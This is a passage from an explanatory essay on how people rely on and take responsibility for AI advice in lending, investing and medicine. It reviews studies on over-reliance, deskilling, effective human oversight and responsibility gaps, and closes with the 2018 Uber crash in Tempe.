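This seems to conflict with Costello's finding that people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess. But someone assessing a complicated loan may have no private knowledge of the borrower. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years, whereas a loan officer may know little about a car buyer beyond the application. Incentives could matter too, since the algorithm's lead was larger at approval thresholds where the decision-maker's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

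Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who decided on small-business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. They found signs that the officers added more to profits when using more soft information (facts that are hard to reduce to numbers) and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. A discussant's slides on the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), give examples of soft information such as a firm's business prospects, support from the owner's family, and the explanation for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem.

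The lender, based in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, had already tried having people alone make its decisions, from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI alone, from 2021 to mid-2023, according to the researchers' slides, also titled *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026). Loan officers then took over again, with the AI as adviser. The change suggests that managers thought officers had something to add. But the economy also changed between these periods, so a simple comparison of profits wouldn't show which arrangement was best.

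How officers approach the advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In Skitka's flight simulation, by contrast, telling people to verify the advice made no difference. Loan officers may have more time to check, and they may have information about an applicant that the AI lacks.

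All studies of lending have trouble counting the applicants who were rejected but would have repaid. A lender finds out if an approved borrower fails to pay, but usually doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have paid. An officer who overrides the AI to approve a loan can therefore be shown to be wrong, but this seldom happens when the officer overrides it to refuse one. A lender that judged its officers only by defaults would reward them for being too cautious.

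### Savers with two different recommendations

Before people could ask chatbots about their savings, some used robo-advisers, automated services that recommend or manage investments. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied these services, and *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes more recent findings. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that robo-advice improved returns relative to risk, especially for people who had put their money into too few investments. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that robo-advice led members of employee savings plans to pay more attention to their investments and trade more.

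Choi and colleagues tested advice from general-purpose chatbots instead. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products. All had workplace pensions in which they bore the investment risk. They saw each product's past returns and risk, made a first choice, received an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. They earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won based on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

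Each participant was randomly given one of two fixed recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one from the same product information. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which model. Half also saw a short rationale.

The researchers scored every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. People given the aggressive advice ended an estimated 0.37 higher on average than those given the conservative advice, which means that 37% of the difference in advice passed through to their choices (confidence interval 30% to 43%).

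| | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Difference between the groups' final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | +3.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | +6.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | +40 points | +14 points |
| Number of products | −3 | −0.8 |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | No detectable difference |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility, so it measures a portfolio's return relative to its risk. The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably changing this ratio. The experiment compared two kinds of advice and had no group without any, so it can't show whether AI advice improves portfolios. The consequences could still be large. Over 20 years, an extra 1.2 percentage points of return a year would raise the expected value of a pension by about a quarter,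 with a wider range of possible results.

Few participants accepted or rejected the advice outright. After seeing it, 81% revised their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. They also made changes that the AI had not suggested. Pass-through was 41% with the rationale and 32% without it. This difference could be due to chance, but a modest effect remains possible.

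Some people kept their own portfolio because they wrongly thought it was better than the AI's. After the task, 27% said that their first portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's. Only 3% had held such a portfolio, or 6% under a different assumption about how the products' returns move together. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But they answered the question after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

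### How the advice sounds

Financial advice can also persuade through its tone. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 American adults to judge advice on personal finance problems such as credit-card debt and emergency savings. They prepared three versions of the advice for each problem, with the same recommendation, figures and main reasons. One had the neutral style of an AI assistant, one the measured style of a financial planner, and one the chatty style of an online forum. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a wrong one and some none.

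Style had broader effects than the label. Participants found the planner's style clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI's, by about a third of a standard deviation, and they worried less that it was misleading or harmful. They also preferred the forum style to the AI style on both counts, though they thought its source less knowledgeable. An expert label made advice seem clearer and its source more knowledgeable. An AI label made no significant difference compared with no label, contrary to what a general aversion to algorithms would predict.

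A chatbot can imitate a financial planner's style, so people may come to trust it more without its advice getting any better. The experiment is limited evidence for this. ChatGPT wrote the AI versions and the researchers wrote the others by hand, so writing quality could explain part of the difference. The forum versions also sometimes contained extra information. And participants only said how comfortable they would be following the advice. People in the Korean experiment chose portfolios, and the wording of the advice had no detectable effect on their choices.

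### When many firms use the same model

If many lenders use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same borrower. Every Credit2B subscriber, for example, sees the same score for a given customer. A doctor's mistake, by contrast, usually harms one patient at a time, and mistakes at different hospitals may be largely unrelated.

Suppose ten lenders each have a 5% chance of overrating a firm. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one overrates it, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they all follow the same model, there is a 5% chance that all ten overrate the firm and a 95% chance that none does. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so a study of individual accuracy would find no difference. But in the second case the firm could borrow far too much from all ten lenders at once, and they would all be hurt if it failed.

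The same applies to numerical forecasts. If *n* forecasts each have an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance of the error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 45% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even averaging a thousand forecasts could not reduce the variance by more than half. An investor who consults ten analysts may therefore learn little more than from consulting one if all ten rely on the same AI.

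Shared errors can also lead lenders to refuse sound businesses. A business that one bank wrongly refuses can apply to another, but this won't help if the second bank uses the same score. The refusals could also make the prediction come true. Credit2B's scores draw on payment records that its subscribers submit each month. If a low score led several suppliers to cut a customer's credit, the customer could run short of cash and start paying late, which would lower its score further.

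Human discretion can make lenders' errors less alike if each lender adds different information. The slider may have had this effect, since suppliers used it most for firms where private knowledge was likely to matter. But Costello and colleagues measured the results of each supplier's lending, not how often several suppliers were wrong about the same customer. Discretion would help less if all suppliers adjusted their credit limits in response to the same news.

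Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasts are becoming more alike. In the 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts had moved closer over time to those of the researchers' own AI, and suggested that analysts were increasingly using similar tools. But forecasts would also converge if analysts simply became more accurate, so this does not show that their errors are more correlated. Chatbots also don't always give everyone the same advice. When Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question 100 times, its most common portfolio appeared only 16 times. The risk of shared errors is more direct when a whole industry uses a single score.

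### Over-reliance without a known right answer

Researchers can count cases of over-reliance in most medical experiments because they know which advice was wrong. They can score an analyst's forecast similarly once the year is over, but one result is weak evidence of whether following the AI was sensible. A brokerage can get better evidence by pooling forecasts from all its analysts, which gives it hundreds of cases, more than any one analyst has. But a market crash could make most of a year's forecasts wrong together, so the brokerage would need results from several years.

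A pension's eventual return doesn't show whether the original portfolio was right, because someone who took a large risk and became rich may still have taken more risk than they could afford. RAIR and RSR, the measures of reliance used in medicine, can't be calculated without knowing which portfolio was right at the start. The Korean savers moved about halfway towards the advice when they revised, which doesn't by itself show whether they relied on the advice too much or too little.

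Some mistakes can still be identified. A person who keeps money in an account paying 4% while owing the same amount on a credit card at 20% is losing money whatever their attitude to risk, provided they don't need the cash at hand. Rejecting advice to repay the card would be under-reliance. Rejecting a recommended portfolio in the false belief that one's own had a higher return and a lower risk would be under-reliance too.

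Random assignment can also reveal over-reliance. The two groups of Korean savers had similar goals on average and started with similar portfolios. Different advice then led one group to take more risk and the other to take less. At least one group must have moved away from the level of risk that suited the savers on average, whatever that level was. The AI models were given only the table of products, so neither recommendation took account of a saver's age, other savings or willingness to bear a loss.

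## What makes approval of AI advice a person's own decision

Two doctors receive the same correct recommendation from an AI system, that a patient needs no further tests because her lung scan shows no tumour. Dr Hale reads the scan, agrees and approves. She would have objected if she had seen a tumour that the system missed. Dr Moss approves without opening the scan, and would have approved any recommendation. The patient gets the same care either way, but only Dr Hale has exercised agency, because only she formed her own judgement and would have acted on it if she had disagreed with the system.

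The doctors differ in what they would have done if the recommendation had been wrong, so a record of correct recommendations cannot show the difference. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases, and Dr Hale catches 70% of its errors and never objects without cause. She would still have about one chance in four of never objecting in 200 recommendations, and her record would look just like Dr Moss's. A hospital would learn more by giving both doctors ten training cases with planted errors. Dr Hale would almost certainly catch at least one, and Dr Moss would catch none.

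### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively, meaning in a way that reduces the system's risks.

| Condition | What the person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on the person's objections |
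| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risks and the possible actions | The person has only a few seconds to take in a warning |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | The work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risks, with due regard for other interests | A racist admissions officer overrules high rankings for applicants of colour |

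Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

A person can exercise agency without providing effective oversight. The racist admissions officer forms his own judgement and acts on it, so the decision is entirely his own, but he increases the risk he is supposed to reduce.

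Dr Moss's case is harder to classify because he could have rejected the recommendation but knew nothing about the scan. On a strict reading, he was not responsible for his approval because he lacked epistemic access, but that is implausible if he chose not to look. Philosophers handle such cases by "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and punches someone. Tom may have been unable to stop himself by then, but he is to blame because he drank willingly. Dr Moss is responsible in the same way if he had time to read the scan.

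### The ability to do otherwise

A doctor's approval of AI advice may seem to be the doctor's own decision only if the doctor could have rejected the advice. This idea applies the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform an action. If Black could tell that Jones was about to decide against it, he would force Jones to choose it, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what happened.

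A hospital could create a milder version of this case if its software secretly discarded every objection and filed the AI's recommendation as approved. Say Dr Hale reads the scan and agrees with the recommendation. The judgement is still hers, but she lacks causal power because her "reject" button has no effect, making it what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Her agency is therefore incomplete, and her review does not protect the patient.

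Some defenders of the principle reply to Frankfurt that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have failed to choose the action *on his own*. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and considers them too slight to explain responsibility, because in the alternative Black would have made Jones act. Others reply that Jones kept the general ability to decide differently, just as a driver without a car still knows how to drive. This ability may matter for responsibility, but it cannot explain the difference between the two doctors, because Dr Moss may be as well trained as Dr Hale and just as able to spot a tumour if he looked.

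Susan Wolf accepts Frankfurt's conclusion for praise but not for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On her view, a doctor who approves a sound recommendation for good reasons deserves credit even if the doctor could not have chosen otherwise. But it would be unreasonable to blame a doctor for approving a bad recommendation if the doctor could not have acted on the reasons against it.

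### Responsiveness to reasons

As an alternative to the principle, Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) distinguish regulative control, which requires real alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. A person has guidance control when their action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. To test this in Frankfurt's example, one leaves Black out and asks whether the process that led Jones to act would have led him to act differently if he had had different reasons. Dr Hale's reading of the scan would have led her to object to a missed tumour, whereas Dr Moss's habit of clicking "approve" would have led to approval whatever the scan showed.

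The process must respond to reasons in a coherent pattern, but it does not have to respond to every good reason. If it had to, nobody who knowingly did wrong would count as acting freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* illustrates the need for a coherent pattern with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz but would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, her behaviour would not show the right kind of sensitivity to reasons. Similarly, Dr Hale may miss some very small tumours and still have guidance control, but a doctor who would object over a small tumour and ignore larger ones just as easy to see would lack it.

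Fischer and Ravizza also separate recognizing a reason from acting on it. One doctor might approve a wrong recommendation because she missed the tumour. Another might see it and approve anyway because objecting would mean an hour of paperwork. Better training could help the first doctor, while simpler paperwork would help the second.

Critics find one consequence of this theory odd. If a doctor ignores a tumour she has seen, she counts as having been in control because she would have responded to some other reason, such as a larger tumour. But if earlier causes fully determine what people do, she would have ignored this tumour every time in the same circumstances. Whether that excuses her is part of the wider dispute over free will. Hospitals can use the test without settling that dispute, because they need to know only how a doctor's decisions vary with the evidence.

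### Time pressure, penalties and opaque advice

A doctor may begin like Dr Hale and end up working like Dr Moss. Suppose a hospital sends her 120 recommendations in a four-hour session, and each scan takes six minutes to read properly. She can read 40 scans and must either approve the other 80 unread or leave them waiting. If she approves those 80, it is more because of the hospital's staffing than her judgement. Sterz and colleagues suggest using software to select the cases that need review. She would then have time to read the selected scans, but the other patients would depend on the software having selected correctly.

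Sterz and colleagues also list exhaustion as a threat to knowledge and self-control. They argue for these effects but don't measure them, and say that many of the links need further research. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies their conditions to designing oversight jobs and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy, which might help people stay attentive.

Penalties for disagreement can weaken agency too. If a doctor has to file a report when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, she may approve a recommendation she doubts, and fear of legal consequences could have the same effect. In Frankfurt's discussion of threats, someone who acts purely out of terror is not responsible for the act, but someone who had already decided on it for their own reasons is, even if the threat would have been enough to compel them. A penalty for overrides therefore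 leaves Dr Hale's approval her own if she agrees with the system after reading the scan, and undermines it only if she approves out of fear.

Opaque advice is a problem when the doctor has nothing to check it against. Dr Hale does not need to know how the AI works to compare "no tumour" with the scan. But suppose the system predicts from the same scan that the patient will have a heart attack within five years, using a pattern no doctor can see. Dr Hale would find no reason in the scan to agree or disagree. She can still ask how accurate the system has been for similar patients, but then she is judging the system more than the patient. She also needs to know what data the system received, because a sound calculation from another patient's blood test would still give the wrong answer.

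### Loss of skill

Doctors may also lose the ability to spot the errors they are supposed to catch. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies performed when it was off. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system can mark possible growths on the screen.

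*Augmentation or erosion?* gives results for 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

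The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI, so the drop could reflect a seasonal change or some other trend. The patients may also have differed, since the later figures cover only those whom doctors examined without AI when it was available. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. A loss of skill is still plausible, because an earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI, which suggests that they searched less actively.

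A later Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

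| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7% lower afterwards (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher), so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Some of them also performed very few examinations in that phase.

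The Norwegian trial is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the system, since it did not help them find more polyps.

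Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after their clinic introduced it. Its design seems closer to that of the Polish study, and its result counts against a general loss of skill, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better examinations later, but they studied only six doctors. The Polish result gives hospitals a reason to measure their doctors' unaided performance regularly, but does not establish that AI use generally erodes skill.

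### Feeling less the author of the outcome

People may also feel less responsible for an outcome when a machine does more of the work. The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Psychologists measure it by asking people about it and through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a movement and its result as shorter when the movement is voluntary.

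*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise had to steer around other aircraft at four levels of automation.

| Level | Chose the new heading | Entered it | Pressed the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
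| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the command and a message showing whether it had worked. At the end of each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, their time estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. The time estimates changed reliably with automation when the real delay was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, but not when it was 0.75 seconds.

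Level 3 is closest to approving AI advice, because the person only confirms what the computer has prepared. Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels but felt less like the cause when they had done less beforehand. Level 4 is less comparable, because participants had no button to press and timed the interval from a light and a sound.

This feeling was accurate, since the participants did contribute less at each step. It would be a problem if it made people less careful, which Berberian and colleagues did not test. Feelings are also an unreliable guide to control. For example, someone may wrongly feel able to resist a cigarette.

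Having a real choice also seems to matter. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, those without one felt they knew less and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Giving overseers more information might therefore do little to make them feel responsible if they still cannot affect the outcome.

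The feeling of authorship also matters in Fischer and Ravizza's theory. On their view, for a process to be someone's own, they must see their actions as making a difference and accept that others may fairly hold them to account. A doctor who comes to regard approval as a formality might no longer meet this condition. Critics object that people could then escape responsibility by refusing to see themselves as responsible, even though that refusal is often part of what they did wrong. Fischer and Ravizza have defended the condition against this objection, but tracing gives a simpler answer for Dr Moss. If he had time to read the scans, he is responsible for letting his approval become a formality.

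### Delegation as a decision

Choosing whose advice to follow is also a decision. A GP who refers a patient to a cardiologist and prescribes the drug the cardiologist recommends may be unable to assess the evidence for it herself. She has still used her judgement, by recognizing that the cardiologist knows more. A doctor can follow an AI system for the same reason. If the system is far more accurate than she is, insisting on her own answer whenever the two answers differ would harm patients.

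Tracing supports this defence. A doctor who has studied a system's record and decided to follow it on routine scans is responsible for the approvals that result, even if she does not read each scan. Her approvals can also respond to reasons, because she would stop following the system if its error rate rose, or if the patient were a child and the developer had tested it only on adults. She has decided on a policy rather than on each patient's case. She can tell a patient why she followed the AI, but she cannot point to anything in the scan that shows there is no tumour.

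The defence works only if she has evidence that the system is reliable for patients like hers and would notice if it became less reliable. Experience may not be enough, since the physicians who treated an invented disease saw the outcomes but generally failed to learn that the AI's labels were irrelevant. A doctor who has lost the skill to read scans would find it even harder to notice a fault, and would have to depend on someone else to audit the system.

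She must also be free to stop delegating. If the hospital requires her to accept every recommendation, the hospital has decided to rely on the AI, even if she signs off on each one. The comparison with a cardiologist is also imperfect because a cardiologist, unlike a program that sees only a scan, may have examined the patient, can ask about an unusual symptom and has to answer for the advice.

Delegation is also a poor defence when other people are counting on an independent check. Suppose a screening programme has two radiologists read every mammogram, but both copy the same AI system's answer. Each may have good reason to trust the system, but the programme gets only one opinion, and the patient wrongly believes that two people have looked at her images. Similarly, a policy of always agreeing with the AI may not satisfy laws that require meaningful human involvement, even if the policy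 is well founded.

Dr Moss could defend his approval if he had checked the system's record on scans like this one, had told the hospital that he no longer read them, and had been ready to stop relying on the system if its errors increased. But he would have approved anything, including an operation on the wrong lung, so he cannot claim to have delegated the decision for a reason.

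## Who is responsible when a joint decision causes harm

Suppose the patient whose scan Dr Hale approved did have a tumour. The AI system reported none, and Dr Hale read the scan carefully but missed the tumour too. The patient learned she had cancer a year later, when treatment was less likely to work. "Who was responsible?" could mean any of five questions.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | The missed tumour |
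|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm? | The developer's, the hospital's and Dr Hale's |
| Blameworthiness | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | Perhaps nobody, if most careful radiologists would have missed the tumour |
| Answerability | Whom can others properly ask for reasons? | Dr Hale about her reading, and the hospital about its choice of system |
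| Accountability | Who must justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences? | Dr Hale to her licensing board, and the hospital to its regulator |
| Liability | Who owes compensation or a penalty under the law? | It depends on the country, but the hospital may have to pay |

If Dr Moss had approved the same scan unread, he would have contributed to the harm just as Dr Hale did, but he would deserve blame and she might not. The patient can ask Dr Hale for her reasons but can't discipline her, as the licensing board can. An employer can be liable without being to blame, since many legal systems make employers pay for their employees' mistakes. If Dr Moss approves a scan unread and the patient turns out to be healthy, he is to blame for being careless but isn't liable, because there is no harm to compensate.

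### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The users of a learning system lack this control or foresight for some of its outcomes.
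3. The system's developers lack it for the same outcomes.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If someone burns down their house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, because everyone knows what a burning candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, operators of a complicated machine can learn from its manual how it will behave, which gives them control over it and makes them responsible for what it does.

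No manual can state exactly how a learning system will behave. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Nobody in the building told it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Better programming would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Users often cannot supervise the system, because it works too fast or has information that they lack. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or deal with the gap they create in morality and law.

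### Objections and replies

Responsibility may not require anyone to foresee the particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he knows he is taking a risk. A hospital that knows its system misses 3% of tumours can expect some patients to go undiagnosed, though it can't tell which. Matthias replied that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But a known error rate can help, because people deserve blame for taking unreasonable risks. If the hospital had found that the system missed fewer tumours than its doctors did, and used it with care, the risk was reasonable and knowing about the 3% would be no ground for blame.

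In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) objects that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. For example, a developer can explain how she designed and tested a system even if she could not have foreseen its error. Matthias's own definition of responsibility includes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs, so his argument is stronger for blame than for answerability. People can also correct an AI system or stop using it. This protects future patients, but the system loses nothing, so no one is held to blame for the harm.

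The premise about users fits some joint decisions better than others. Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in microscope images, meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He dismissed having an expert check each diagnosis, because with enough experts nobody would need the machine. Hospitals have since found reasons to use experts and machines together, as in the Swedish screening trial, where a radiologist read every mammogram. Dr Hale could also read the scan and reject the recommendation, so she had some control over the outcome. She would have had far less control if the advice had been opaque or her time too short, and responsibility might then lie with whoever decided to rely on the system or set her workload.

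The lung-cancer program also casts doubt on the premise about developers. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. They could not predict which patients would get a false alarm, but they chose which kind of error would be more common. Developers also choose the training data, the tests and whether the system continues to learn after its release. If they have no way of finding out how the system will behave with patients, releasing it may be reckless. Those who believe there is a responsibility gap can reply that testing cannot cover every case, so even a careful developer may face an error that nobody could have anticipated.

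The conclusion also does not follow from the premises about users and developers alone, because managers choose which system to buy, how many scans each doctor must read and whether anyone will monitor the results. A gap in responsibility remains only when all of these people took reasonable care and the patient was still harmed. The harm to Dr Hale's patient may be such a case.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when such gaps really occur and why anyone should worry about them. People already live with harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance.

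One reason to worry when no one is to blame is that blame makes people more careful. A doctor who harms a patient may feel guilty and check more thoroughly next time, while a machine feels no guilt. Liability can replace much of this incentive, because a developer that has to pay for every missed tumour has a reason to prevent them even when it is not to blame. But compensation does not give a grieving family someone who did wrong and can admit it. The two sides still disagree about whether the family is owed that when everyone took care.

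Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some responsibility gaps because they can relieve people of the burden of tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might be relieved to let a machine choose. However, someone still has to decide how the machine will choose, so the burden may only move to a person who never meets the patients.

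### Many hands

Now suppose several people were careless. The developer had tested the system on few patients over 70 and hadn't told the hospital. The hospital had raised the threshold for flagging scans to reduce its doctors' workload. Dr Moss approved the scan without opening it. Any one of them could have prevented the missed diagnosis by acting properly, so each can truthfully tell the patient that either of the others could have prevented it.

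So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, extended it to software, which large teams build partly from other people's code. She thought some habits made the problem worse, such as treating bugs as inevitable and selling software while disclaiming liability for it.

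In a responsibility gap, investigators with all the facts would find nobody who met the conditions for responsibility, whereas in a case of many hands they would find several people who did. Having several people responsible does not reduce what each of them did wrong, so three people who could each have prevented a death do not each deserve a third of the blame for it.

The remedies differ too. Records of the threshold change and of which scans Dr Moss opened would help establish who was at fault, but they would not make anyone blameworthy if nobody was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to give one. Without records, a hospital could mistake a case of many hands for a responsibility gap, and the people who had been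 careless would avoid blame.

The term "responsibility gap" adds to the confusion. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The distinction is useful in practice because a hospital that doesn't know who made a decision needs better records, while one that put the wrong person in control needs to reorganize the work.

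### The moral crumple zone and the death in Tempe

One person can also get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

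On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning fault or liability.

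| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.2 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision but holds back its brakes for one second |
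| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators had sometimes met pedestrians doing so. Uber had also limited automatic braking to about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and the system would not brake hard if doing so could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. The one-second delay was meant to prevent sudden manoeuvres after false alarms.

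The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had turned it off during testing because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that her personal phone was streaming a video the whole time, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. Vasquez told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records did not support this. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on another phone while the video played on the passenger seat.

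The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

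The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so another county took over the case (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019 that county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, Reuters). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

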